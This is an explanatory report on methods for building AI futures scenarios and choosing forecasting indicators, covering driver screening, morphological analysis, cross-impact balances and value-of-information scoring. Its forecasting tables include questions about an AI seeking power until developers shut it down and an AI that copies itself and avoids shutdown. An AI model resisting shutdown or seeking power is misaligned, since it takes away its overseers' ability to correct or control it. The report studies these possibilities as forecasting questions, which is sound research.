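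With feedback, a variable can be both upstream and downstream of another, as job loss is with AI capability. In "Transformation Economy", unemployment leads to mass protests against AI. CFG thinks a public backlash would make an international safety agreement more likely, and such an agreement would restrict further development. The order of events is clear only if each variable has a date. For example, redundancies in 2027 can contribute to a treaty in 2028, which slows AI in 2029. CFG's yes-or-no conditions have no dates, but CFG restored the sequence when it wrote its scenarios year by year.

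Discontinuous takeoff is the clearest example of this difficulty. CFG defined it as a leap from half-automated AI research to artificial superintelligence in less than a month. It discarded the variable as upstream because such a leap would mostly raise the chance of misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. But the leap starts from partly automated research, so it is downstream of one core parameter as well as upstream of another. It would also affect more than misalignment. A government that normally takes a year to pass a law could not pass one within that month, and the developer that made the leap might gain a lead that nobody could close. CFG still wrote a takeoff scenario after dropping takeoff as a variable.

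The nine core parameters are not independent either. CFG ruled out an arms race without automated AI research because it did not expect governments to treat AI as a national security priority until that research was automated. Two other parameters overlap by definition. If an American developer is a year ahead of everyone, it is also a year ahead of China, so the American lead can't be narrow. The Government Office for Science has the same problem. It calls for independent axes in its glossary, but explains in its annex how each of its six axes affects the others. Some of these effects could go either way. Poor security might come from a lack of cooperation between states, or it might frighten them into cooperating.

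Teams can therefore check whether a driver could still vary enough to change the plan once they have fixed all the others. This test is more useful than requiring full independence, which is too strict. Labour displacement passes, and so does discontinuous takeoff if the plan relies on having time to react.

The causal test also doesn't account for who will use the list. CFG discarded information security at AI companies as upstream, because it matters mainly through its effects on model theft and on China's ability to catch up. For a government's security service, being upstream is a reason to keep it, because the service can improve company security but has little control over the size of the American lead.

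### Asking experts to score the list

Teams can ask a larger group to do the scoring. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions with 47 possible conditions. The takeoff dimension, for instance, includes slow and fast conditions. They asked AI researchers, risk analysts and members of AI safety forums to rate the conditions, and received 42 completed surveys on impact and 79 on likelihood.

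A team's choice of screening method can decide whether it keeps fast takeoff, one of the most debated drivers in the field. Fast takeoff had the highest impact rating of all 47 conditions, 88 out of 100, and a likelihood rating of 45. A team that charts drivers by importance and uncertainty would therefore keep it for its scenarios. CFG's causal test removed a similar variable, although CFG's version, with its one-month limit, is probably more extreme than what many respondents had in mind.

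Respondents judged the likelihood of each condition separately, so the ratings are not probabilities. For the arrival of advanced AI in under 20 years, in 20 to 40 years and in over 40 years, they were 42, 66 and 43, which add up to 151. The impact scale measures consequences for security and stability, so international cooperation scored only 13. An arms race scored 86, and the 73-point gap between the two is the best sign of how much that driver matters. The gap is 68 points for the speed of takeoff, but only 13 for the dominant type of risk, where misuse, technical failure and structural risks all had fairly high ratings. A team that wanted a shorter list could drop that driver first.

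Kilian and colleagues also looked for overlap by calculating correlations between the ratings of different dimensions. The ratings for competition between developers and for the type of organisation that builds advanced AI had a correlation of 0.993. Even a correlation that high isn't enough reason to merge them, because it is between averaged opinions, and an arms race between companies would call for different policies from one between states.

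### Does the team decide the list?

Kilian and his co-authors, who worked at or with the US National Intelligence University, chose the 14 dimensions before the survey began. These include race dynamics, regions and international governance but not employment, so respondents could not rate it. CFG also left jobs out, and the specialisms it names in its panel of 20 experts are AI forecasting, Chinese AI governance, American national security and biological risks. The British team gave jobs their own axis. It ran workshops with 13 government bodies, including the Treasury and the education department, and its outside advisers included the economists Anton Korinek and Diane Coyle.

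This fits the objection that a team's composition determines its list, but it could equally be explained by the teams' different purposes. The British office was writing for every department, while CFG was writing for people who make decisions about advanced AI. Economists working to CFG's brief might also have dropped job loss.

There is some evidence that workshops and peer review correct for a narrow team, but reviewers find it easier to improve what is in a draft than to notice what is missing. Reviewers prompted the British office to separate jobs from adoption. CFG added a second ending after its experts persuaded it that an arms race might settle into a long stand-off rather than end in war. In both cases, however, the reviewers were responding to existing work. The first thing CFG's panel saw was a set of draft scenarios built on the nine parameters. The British team of 2026 started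 from the 2023 list. It split one item, moved another and changed some titles, but it removed no themes and added none that the old list had missed altogether.

Both teams acknowledge limits to their methods. The Government Office for Science prepared its first set quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and warned that it might have missed some perspectives. CFG left out people who work in industry to keep its scenarios free of commercial interests, so it did not hear from those who know most about unreleased systems. The Government Office for Science consulted people from Google DeepMind and IBM, who have that knowledge but also a commercial interest in the results.

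The two groups of advisers also overlap, since Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs contributed to both CFG's scenarios and the British ones of 2026. The agreement on four themes is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be. Adding more advisers of the same kind would not help much. Kilian and his co-authors found that newcomers' ratings varied widely while experienced respondents stayed closer to the average, which they attributed to more nuanced judgement. The pattern could equally mean that people who work in one field share its assumptions.

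A better remedy, from *The Futures Toolkit*, is to run several sessions with different groups and compare their charts. The labour ministry could ask one group of AI researchers and another of personnel managers and trade union officials to come up with their own drivers before seeing a published list. The second group might bring up professional liability insurance, which could stop a firm from letting AI sign off its accounts however capable the system is. If the researchers had left it out, the ministry would have found a gap in its list by spending one extra afternoon.

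## How are a few drivers combined into scenarios?

Even a few drivers produce far more combinations than anyone will read about, so scenario teams have to discard most of them. Their reasons for discarding combinations vary widely, and a reader who doesn't know those reasons can easily mistake the few that remain for everything that could happen.

### The two-axis grid

The grid that Shell's French planners tried in 1970 uses only two critical uncertainties, one on each axis, and each of its four corners is a scenario. The labour ministry might put how fast firms adopt AI on one axis and whether they use it to assist staff or replace them on the other. Four scenarios are easy to remember, and the grid shows exactly how they differ.

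A grid with two drivers as its axes leaves the other drivers unspecified. If three others matter and each has two possible outcomes, each corner covers 2³ = 8 different futures, and the writer picks one of them, often without noticing. Five drivers also allow ten different pairs of axes, so two teams that agree on all five can still produce quite different scenarios. If the two chosen drivers usually move together, two of the corners describe futures that hardly anyone believes in.

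### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis keeps all the drivers. The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed it at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s (Álvarez and Ritchey, *Applications of General Morphological Analysis*, 2015), and it later spread from engineering design to policy analysis. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) treats two-way classifications such as the grid as the smallest case of the method.

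The team gives each driver a fixed set of states and forms every combination that has one state from each driver. The number of combinations is the product of the numbers of states, which soon becomes unmanageable. So the team checks whether each pair of states could hold in the same future and removes every combination that contains an incompatible pair. The team then groups the remaining combinations or selects from them.

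This saves work because pairs multiply more slowly than combinations. N drivers with v states each have v^N combinations but only ½N(N − 1) × v² pairs:

| Drivers and states | Combinations | Pairs to check |
|---|---|---|
| Five drivers, two states (British team, 2023) | 32 | 40 |
| Nine drivers, two states (CFG) | 512 | 144 |
| Six drivers, five states (British team, 2026) | 15,625 | 375 |
| Seven drivers, six states | 279,936 | 756 |

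The British team of 2023 had only 32 combinations, fewer than the number of pairs, so it could have read through them all instead of checking pairs. On larger grids, checking pairs saves a lot of work. Ritchey reports that it can remove 90 or even 99 per cent of the combinations in a typical set.

Excluding inconsistent pairs of driver states can also remove plausible scenarios. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, advises teams to exclude a pair only when the two states conflict directly, not when they conflict through a third driver. Suppose a chip shortage rules out very high AI adoption, and large job losses usually come with very high adoption. If a team therefore excluded "chip shortage with large job losses", it would miss the scenario in which a moderate number of firms use scarce AI mainly to replace staff.

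The check sometimes leaves in combinations that conflict, because three states can be incompatible even when any two of them fit together. For example, any two of these can be true at once: nearly all firms use AI, firms use it mostly to replace staff, and office employment holds steady. All three can be true only if many new office jobs appear.

### From 32 combinations to five

The first British scenarios used five axes, each simplified to two outcomes, which made 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The Government Office for Science called this simplification "unrealistically binary". The team tested each outcome against every other and removed the combinations it found particularly implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. An expert vote then helped the team choose five that were sufficiently diverse and interesting.

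The office's methodology chapter gives these totals but doesn't list the pairs of outcomes that the team ruled out. There may not have been many, since each excluded pair removes 8 of the 32 combinations. Four exclusions would be enough to leave exactly 13 combinations if they formed a chain, with one outcome on each axis ruling out one on the next. Anyone who disagreed with one of those four judgements would be left with 15 or 16.

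The vote removed eight combinations that had passed the test. The office had also decided to leave out any scenario that was largely benign. Most of the experts it consulted agreed that dealing with the risks would take government action, and the scenarios assume no new British policy. The office stated that better futures were possible, but none of the five scenarios describes a future in which things mostly go well.

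In 2026 the Government Office for Science added a scenario called "Augmented Growth" to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. It also replaced the two extremes on each axis with a five-point scale. Its new methodology chapter repeats the 2023 totals and gives no count for the much larger grid the scale creates, so readers can't tell how systematically the team searched it.

### From 512 combinations to ten

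CFG chose morphological analysis because it wanted to go beyond two axes. Its nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and it lists four that it excluded:

- AI research is not automated, and nobody knows a method for aligning very capable systems.
- There is a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead over China, but no multilateral safety agreement.
- Powerful open-weight models exist, and guardrails against misuse are insufficient.
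- The United States and China are in an AI arms race, but AI research is not automated.

The number of survivors below is a calculation from these rules, not a figure that CFG gives. The nine parameters fall into four groups that no rule connects, so the groups can be counted separately and multiplied. In the group of automated research, alignment and arms race, all four combinations with automated research survive but only one without it, which makes 5. The group of front-runner, American lead and agreement loses one of its eight combinations, leaving 7. Open models and guardrails lose one of four, leaving 3. No rule mentions economically useful agents, so both states remain:

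5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210

The rules therefore remove 302 combinations, or 59 per cent, well short of Ritchey's 90 per cent. The CFG team used judgement to reduce the remaining 210 to about ten narratives. It looked for broad world states that it considered essential, such as an escalating conflict between the United States and China, and merged variants when it judged that changing another parameter wouldn't alter what the story meant for a decision-maker. This is a reasonable approach, but readers can't check the merging as they can the four rules.

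CFG's wording of two of the rules contradicts its own definitions. It defines a narrow American lead as less than one year, but explains the second rule as if the parameter meant a lead of at least one year. The rule makes more sense with the original definition. If some developer is a year ahead of everyone and the Americans are not a year ahead of China, then the front-runner isn't American. The rule therefore mainly removes a world led by a Chinese company.

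The rule on open-weight models excludes the wrong combination. CFG says it wanted to keep the futures in which people misuse such models, but it lists the combination with insufficient guardrails for exclusion. Reversing the rule would still leave 210 combinations, but 70 of them would be different. The guardrails parameter is also a poor measure of what happens to open models, because it covers only closed models and biological design tools.

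Ritchey regards the pair check as a way to expose badly defined terms, and it does that here. The slip probably did little harm to the finished scenarios, which also went through months of discussion and expert feedback. In "Decentralised Mayhem", one of the endings in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), outsiders strip the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model and hackers use the results on a huge scale, so CFG evidently followed its explanation rather than the combination it had written down.

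The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* presents five scenarios, each with two endings. It introduces them by two variables, the speed of progress and whether one actor or many develop the most advanced AI. This reduces the nine parameters to another two-axis map, though the five scenarios cannot match its four corners one to one. Özcan and her co-authors call the map a useful guide but acknowledge that its axes are "not precisely defined".

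### Impossible, unlikely or not useful

Ritchey gives three grounds for excluding a pair. Some pairs are logically contradictory. In a Swedish study of bomb shelters, for example, a policy of building only in the largest cities contradicted a policy of giving everybody the same quality of shelter. Other pairs conflict with experience, such as earthquakes paired with a strategy of preventing them. The rest violate a norm about what is desirable or sensible, and Ritchey wants teams to use these exclusions carefully and label them clearly.

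A team can exclude a combination of drivers because it is contradictory, because it looks unlikely, or because it fails a norm, which in AI scenarios is usually that a scenario should be useful to its reader. Exclusions based on a norm should be labelled, because the three grounds don't last equally well. A contradiction rules a combination out permanently. A combination that looks unlikely should be restored if the evidence changes. For example, CFG's rule against an arms race before AI research is automated would have to be dropped if governments started one merely because they expected that automation. A combination that a team dropped as not useful is still possible, and another reader may need it.

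CFG says it left out powerful open models without large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers, and because it wanted a manageable number of scenarios. It gives a similar reason for the alignment rule, since it considers alignment a less critical concern as long as AI research is not automated. The rules based on plausibility, which cover the front-runner and the arms race, would alone leave 336 combinations. The open-weight rule then removes 84 and the alignment rule another 42, so CFG dropped 126 of the 336, more than a third, for lack of relevance.

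Treating the 210 remaining combinations as the full range of futures would be misleading. Alignment is solved in every combination without automated AI research, although CFG only meant that alignment matters less there. CFG could have avoided this by merging the solved and unsolved cases and marking alignment as "either". If CFG had applied its rule as intended, an official deciding whether to restrict open models would also find no combination in which such models exist and misuse stays under control. The finished scenarios correct this in part, since "A Bright Winter" has widely available open models and no catastrophe, but only after AI progress has stalled.

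The five British scenarios of 2026 leave out a future that matters more to the labour ministry, one in which AI could do most office work but most offices wouldn't allow it to. No scenario with a capability score of 3 or above has an adoption score below 4. The Government Office for Science explains that it generally assumed more capable AI would lead to more adoption, but acknowledges that legal, organisational and cultural barriers could keep adoption low. A ministry that tested its plan only against these scenarios would never consider that possibility. The ministry also can't treat the share of scenarios with heavy job losses as a probability, because the team chose the scenarios partly for contrast.

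### Cross-impact balances

A pair check gives a yes or a no, so it can't weigh one strong influence against two weak ones. Cross-impact balances, a method that the German researcher Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, replaces the yes or no with a score. For each state of each driver, experts judge how far it promotes or hinders each state of every other driver, usually from −3 to +3. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, write the total for state l of driver j as

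θ_{j,l}(z) = Σ_{i≠j} C_{i→j}(z_i, l)

where z is the combination, z_i is the state of driver i in it, and C is the score that this state gives to state l of driver j. The combination is consistent if every driver is in the state with the highest total, in other words the state that the others most favour. Ties are allowed.

Suppose the labour ministry has three drivers with two states each: AI capability (moderate or high), insurance against AI errors (refused or offered) and adoption by firms (low or high). The scores below are invented. A positive score favours offered insurance or high adoption, and a negative score favours refused insurance or low adoption by the same amount.

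| If this is the case | Insurance offered | High adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Capability is moderate | −2 | −1 |
| Capability is high | +1 | +2 |
| Insurers refuse cover | | −3 |
| Insurers offer cover | | +1 |
| Adoption is low | −2 | |
| Adoption is high | +1 | |

Capability depends on developers abroad, so it gets no points from the other two drivers and either of its states is consistent. With high capability, cover offered and high adoption, insurance gets 1 + 1 = 2 and adoption gets 2 + 1 = 3. Both totals are positive and both drivers are in their higher state, so the combination is consistent. With high capability, cover refused and low adoption, insurance gets 1 − 2 = −1 and adoption gets 2 − 3 = −1. Both totals are negative and both drivers are in their lower state, so this combination is also consistent. In this second case, insurers refuse cover because few firms use AI and there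 is little claims history, and firms hold back from using AI because they can't get cover.

With moderate capability, cover offered and high adoption, insurance scores −2 + 1 = −1, so insurers would withdraw and the combination fails. Three of the eight combinations pass, two with high capability and one with moderate capability, cover refused and low adoption. They include the future missing from the British scenarios, in which capable AI exists but firms hardly use it.

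That result depends on a single number, the −3 that refusal of cover counts against adoption. If it were −1, the adoption total in the second combination would be 2 − 1 = +1, firms would go ahead without insurance, and the combination would no longer be consistent. The ministry would do well to ask some insurers before relying on the result.

Ross and Ross warn that a combination can pass the consistency test and still make a story that doesn't hold together. A country can evidently also be in a combination that the test rejects, since the starting state for 2025 in their study of German energy policy was not in balance. With AI changing so fast, some of the rejected combinations may deserve a scenario.

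### Automated scenario sets

Workshops are slow, and a team that has spent months on its combinations will be reluctant to start again when conditions change. Several researchers have therefore used software for parts of the work. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of long-term futures for human technology, used it for a small part. The language model Claude supplied arguments about whether pairs of states were compatible, and the human researchers then scored each pair from 0 to 3 themselves.

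Ross and Ross use a single language model to play five energy experts, who argue with one another and agree on 15 drivers for Germany up to 2050, three states for each, and a score for each influence between them. This gives 3¹⁵ combinations, more than 14 million. Ross and Ross run 10,000 simulations instead of checking every combination, and vary the scores at random in each simulation, more widely where the panel was less confident. A combination that depends on one doubtful number, like the ministry's, should then appear in only some of the runs. Finally, ten simulated stakeholders choose one pathway from a shortlist of four, instructed to prefer those that reach net zero by 2050.

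The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, so anyone can trace how the panel reached a score. Ross and Ross do not compare the scores with those of human experts, so it is unclear how good the panel's scores are. One model plays all five characters, so they probably share its blind spots even when they disagree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that some participants in the workshop it grew out of had concerns about replacing human experts with language models, but there was also strong interest in testing the idea. Checking the models' estimates against real outcomes remains an unsolved problem. Comparing them with human estimates would be of limited help, because groups of human experts also disagree with each other.

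*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) uses a planning program instead of a language model, and chooses scenarios for diversity. The analyst lists the actors, what each of them wants and which events can happen. The program looks for every outcome that a chain of, say, five events can reach, and returns one story for each. Stories that leave the drivers in the same final states count as one, even if their events differ. The program does not rank outcomes by likelihood, so familiar futures get no advantage.

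It does require a useful scenario to change something the organisation cares about and to have an outcome that differs from what the organisation expects. The set therefore leaves out the expected future by design.

Abdelwahed and his co-authors tried the program on six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021: China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Each driver was whether one of the 15 possible pairs would be at war, which allows 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. With a limit of five events, the program returned eight scenarios. Five pairs were at war in at least one of them. Three of those pairs fought before 2026 (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten pairs did.

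Five pairs picked at random would include all three wars only about 2 per cent of the time. But seven pairs were already rated hostile or tense in the researchers' input data, and all three wars were among them. Listing those seven would have caught every war, with two more false alarms. The researchers also looked back from 2026, already knowing which countries had fought, and they offer the exercise as an illustration, not a standalone test.

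The stories were less accurate than their outcomes. In the story that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Russia first masses forces, as it did along the border in 2021. But Ukraine also appeals to Iran for support and then threatens Russia, so an analyst who took warning signs from the story would have had one good sign and two misleading ones.

The limit on the number of events also matters. When the researchers raised it from five to seven, the number of outcomes rose from eight to eleven. One of the new outcomes combined the war in Ukraine with a war between Iran and the United States, as happened in June 2025. In a second trial, on shipping through the Suez Canal, the set of outcomes included the diversion of container ships away from the Red Sea that began in December 2023. In January 2024, Tesla, Volvo Cars and other manufacturers then halted European plants for lack of parts. The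 set did not include such a halt, because it would have taken more than five events. A carmaker that had treated the set as the full range would not have planned for a plant shutdown.

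## How do forecasters find the questions worth tracking?

Planners who want to know which of their scenarios is unfolding need signs that will either appear or fail to appear fairly soon, especially when the outcome is decades away. For example, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 matters to decisions today, but planners can't wait until then to make them.

Forecasters look for near-term questions whose answers would change their forecast of a distant outcome. Forecasting websites carry hundreds of questions about AI, but people often pick these because they are interesting in themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a way to score how much a forecaster would learn from the answer to each question.

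### Value of information

A question is useful if its answer could go either way and would change the forecast. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, combine these two conditions in a single number, the value of information (VOI). For a distant outcome U and an indicator c, it is

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + (1 − P(c)) × KL(P(U|not c) ‖ P(U))

where P(U|c) is the probability of the outcome if the indicator occurs. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a yes-or-no outcome it is

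KL(p ‖ q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Each KL term measures how far one answer would move the forecast, and the formula weights the two terms by how likely each answer is.

Suppose the labour ministry puts the risk of mass office redundancies by 2030 at 10 per cent. It sees a 20 per cent chance that a large bank will hand a whole department to AI by the end of 2027. If that happens, the ministry would raise the risk to 30 per cent, and if not, it would lower it to 5. The numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.1. The calculation is then:

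- If the bank does it: 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.9) ≈ 0.222
- If it does not: 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.1) + 0.95 log₂(0.95/0.9) ≈ 0.024
- VOI: 0.2 × 0.222 + 0.8 × 0.024 ≈ 0.064 bits

A figure in bits means little on its own, so McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the maximum possible, which is the information gained from learning the outcome itself. For a 10 per cent risk the maximum is 0.469 bits, and the question about the bank is worth 13.6 per cent of that.

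Dramatic events often score lower than expected. An event that would push the ministry's risk to 90 per cent but has only a 1 per cent chance of happening scores 5.5 per cent of the maximum, because it will almost certainly not happen and the ministry would learn very little from its absence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a set of published forecasts, a participant called Eve gave deadly AI-assisted cyberattacks a 15 per cent chance by 2030. Eve put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3 per cent whether or not such attacks happened, so the question's value of information (VOI) was zero.

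The score depends entirely on the forecaster's own probabilities, so someone who misjudges the indicator will also misjudge its value. The score measures changes in belief, which may not change any decision. If the ministry would start the same retraining scheme whether the probability was 5 per cent or 30 per cent, it has little reason to watch the bank.

A companion measure, the value of discrimination (VOD), estimates how far an answer would narrow a disagreement between two people:

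VOD = D − [q × D(c) + (1 − q) × D(not c)]

D is the two people's current disagreement, D(c) and D(not c) are what their disagreement would be after each answer, and q is a compromise between their probabilities for the indicator. The KL divergence again measures disagreement, as what each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. A negative VOD means the two expect to disagree more once they know the answer.

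*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two imaginary forecasters. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent and Bob at 40 per cent. Both would say 90 per cent if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1 per cent if it did not. They differ because Alice gives such growth a 1 per cent chance and Bob gives it 44 per cent. Once they know whether it happened, they will almost agree, so the question scores 99.3 per cent of the maximum VOD. If they had agreed on the chance of explosive growth but not on what it would lead to, they could have disagreed as much after learning the answer as before.

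### Conditional trees

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether experts could come up with better questions than the ones already on forecasting websites. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named an event that could happen by about 2030, had at least a 10 per cent chance, and would raise that probability a lot. Assuming this event had happened, they named a later one, and then usually a third. Together, the events form a conditional tree, a branching diagram that shows how the probability of the final outcome changes with each event.

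The interviews produced 75 questions. Most of the ideas were too vague to forecast, so the institute's staff wrote the resolution criteria. One expert feared that AI would shut large numbers of people out of some important part of life, for example by blacklisting them. The final question listed several events that would count as such exclusion if they happened by 2030, such as AI systems keeping at least 5 per cent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

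Eight superforecasters gave each question about a minute, and the institute used these quick answers to help choose a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. In total, they scored 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular ones from Metaculus and a similar site, Manifold. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

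| Question | Source | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective (by 2050) | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI shuts many people out of voting, assets or other basics (by 2030) | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (to 2030) | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved superintelligence alignment (by mid-2027) | Platforms | 0.28% |
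| AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet (by 2030) | Platforms | 0.27% |

The interview questions were nine times as informative as the platform questions, but still not very informative. Those due by 2030 averaged about 1.2 per cent of the maximum, against roughly 0.1 per cent for the platform questions.

A single person also accounts for much of the second row. This superforecaster gave the event a 0.5 per cent chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1 to 10 per cent if it happened. Half of that person's total risk therefore came from this event (0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005), which made the question worth 25 per cent of the maximum. For the other seven, it was worth about 0.5 per cent on average. Using their average instead would cut the mean for the interview questions due by 2030 by about a third, but those questions would still be well ahead.

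The comparison also favoured the interview questions, because the institute had chosen most of them partly for their VOI in the quick round, which the same eight people judged. It chose the platform questions for their popularity. The study therefore shows that a deliberate search finds better questions than popularity does, but the ratio of nine could easily change with another panel. McCaslin and colleagues warn against putting much weight on the rankings, and none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

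Eleven experts, who on average put the risk of extinction at 17 per cent, also scored some of the questions. Questions due by 2030 averaged 0.63 per cent of the maximum score, compared with 5.9 per cent for later ones. These experts, the people most worried about AI, therefore expected to learn little from this decade's events.

All of these scores rest on conditional forecasts, which people find hard to make. Suppose someone gives extinction a 5 per cent chance, a warning sign a 50 per cent chance, and extinction a 20 per cent chance if the warning sign appears. The last two figures alone imply a 10 per cent risk, twice the stated total. Forecasters in the study often made this kind of mistake at first, and the survey software prompted them to correct it. These corrections can make the forecasts consistent without making them accurate, and there is little research on how accurate conditional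 forecasts are.

### Clusters of linked questions

Forecasters can't simply add up the scores of separate questions. If two large banks always copy each other, the labour ministry learns almost nothing more by tracking both than by tracking one. Two signs that mean little separately may also be alarming together.

To deal with this, McCaslin and colleagues took four of the highest-scoring questions and asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of yes and no answers. Two of the questions were those at the top of the table. The third was whether experts would come to consider extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap, and the fourth was whether developers would have to shut down an AI that was seeking power. Seven people replied, and each had to give the 16 combinations probabilities that added up to 100 per cent.

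Their average risk of extinction was 0.94 per cent. If all four events happened, it would rise 10.7 times, to about 10 per cent, and if none did, it would fall to about 0.3 per cent. Even after all four warnings, then, the superforecasters would be less worried than the experts already were. (Months earlier the superforecasters' average had been only 0.25 per cent. Two people had since raised their estimates about fourfold, perhaps because of events and perhaps because of the exercise itself.)

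The number of judgements doubles with each added question, so ten questions would need 1,024 from each person. It takes less work to combine several conditions into one question. For example, one question from the interviews combined high spending on computing power, agreement among experts that alignment is very difficult, and too little political attention to safety. A "yes" is a strong signal, but after a "no" the forecaster still has to find out which condition wasn't met.

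### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

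Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued in an online forum and met in pairs for video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view before the two looked for cruxes. From about 250 ideas, the institute selected 33 for forecasts that would take about ten minutes each and prepared four more for forecasts that would take about an hour.

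The sceptics' median risk went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Some of the fall had nothing to do with the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the political response to AI after GPT-4 came out. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Small shifts are common in this kind of exercise. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 per cent of the scholars surveyed described a change in belief, 24 per cent described none, and 41 per cent called it complicated.

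The two groups would learn from quite different events. The table gives the median share of maximum VOI for some of their top questions. All but the first are due by 2030.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth exceeds 15% in some year before 2070 | 8.93% | 0.02% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about AI risk | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Major powers go to war | 2.04% | 0.00% |
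| METR or a similar group finds that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Technologies that could cause extinction make progress | 0.00% | 0.45% |

The concerned participants already took the theoretical case for danger seriously, and much of their uncertainty was about whether anyone would solve alignment. The sceptics gave theoretical arguments little weight but would respond to demonstrations of harm or of dangerous abilities, so the METR question was one of the few that mattered to both groups. It was also the best question for narrowing the disagreement, yet it would reduce the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The median sceptic put the chance of a "yes" at 1 per cent, and a "yes" would have raised their estimate of the risk only to 1 per cent.

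Arithmetic limits how much forecasters can expect to change their minds. To be consistent, a person who puts a risk at 0.1 per cent must see at most a one-in-ten chance of later putting it above 1 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that if one question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. Alice and Bob are an exception because they agree on what explosive growth would mean.

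Individuals found somewhat better questions for themselves. The best question for the median concerned participant was worth 5.3 per cent of the maximum, and the best for the median sceptic was worth 9.5 per cent. People within each group evidently disagreed about which questions were best.

The results also show how easily a planner can pick a poor indicator. Both groups rated "our most trusted peers change their minds" highly, but that question is of limited use as an early warning because it doesn't identify what changed the peers' minds. Six questions had no value for the median person in either group, including whether American growth would average more than 4 per cent from 2023 to 2030. That is not a reason for the labour ministry to drop growth from its list, because a question that is useless for forecasting extinction may be very useful for forecasting job losses, the ministry's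 outcome.

### When the same question means different things

One result casts doubt on the conditional forecasts. In the quick round, the concerned group's median risk was 37 per cent if AI caused two increasingly deadly disasters, and about 23 per cent if it did not. In the longer round, which worded the question more carefully, the risk after such disasters was 17 per cent. The same group had first treated the disasters as a sign of higher risk and then as a sign of lower risk. In a discussion of the trees study, the Forecasting Research Institute attributed the lower figure mainly to the chance that disasters would push governments and companies to act. Experts in the trees study, however, became more worried after a different kind of warning, the one about people shut out of voting or their assets. The institute suggested that the type of warning or the tiny samples might explain the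 difference.

Forecasters can also read "if this happens" in two ways. New safety laws might reduce the danger, but their passage might also be a sign that AI had become frightening enough for governments to act. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants considered everything the event would imply about the world, so their answers don't show whether the event itself would help.

Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, makes a broader objection to giving everyone the same list of questions. People who disagree often use different basic concepts. Someone who thinks in terms of "institutional competence" may regard questions about two government crises as practically the same question, while someone who thinks governments handle each kind of crisis differently will need both. A shared list forces one person's concepts on the other, and the resulting scores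 can hide the real source of the disagreement.

One question in the trees study asked whether the world would still have no aligned AGI by 2070. It was the experts' most informative question, worth 14.7 per cent of the maximum. A "yes" would have raised their estimate of the risk by half on average, but lowered the superforecasters' estimate by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters pictured a world without any AGI, while a worried expert could easily picture one with an unaligned AGI, so the two groups may have interpreted the question differently.

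Molly proposes that two people each build a tree and then put probabilities on both trees. They can then check whether they disagree about which factors matter, how likely each one is, how strongly it affects the outcome, or how the factors are connected. The labour ministry's AI researchers and personnel managers could swap trees this way, as well as compare their lists of drivers.

*Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on AI debates in a podcast, compares whole arguments by separating their definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. This is useful to do before writing forecasting questions, since no event can settle a disagreement about definitions or morals.

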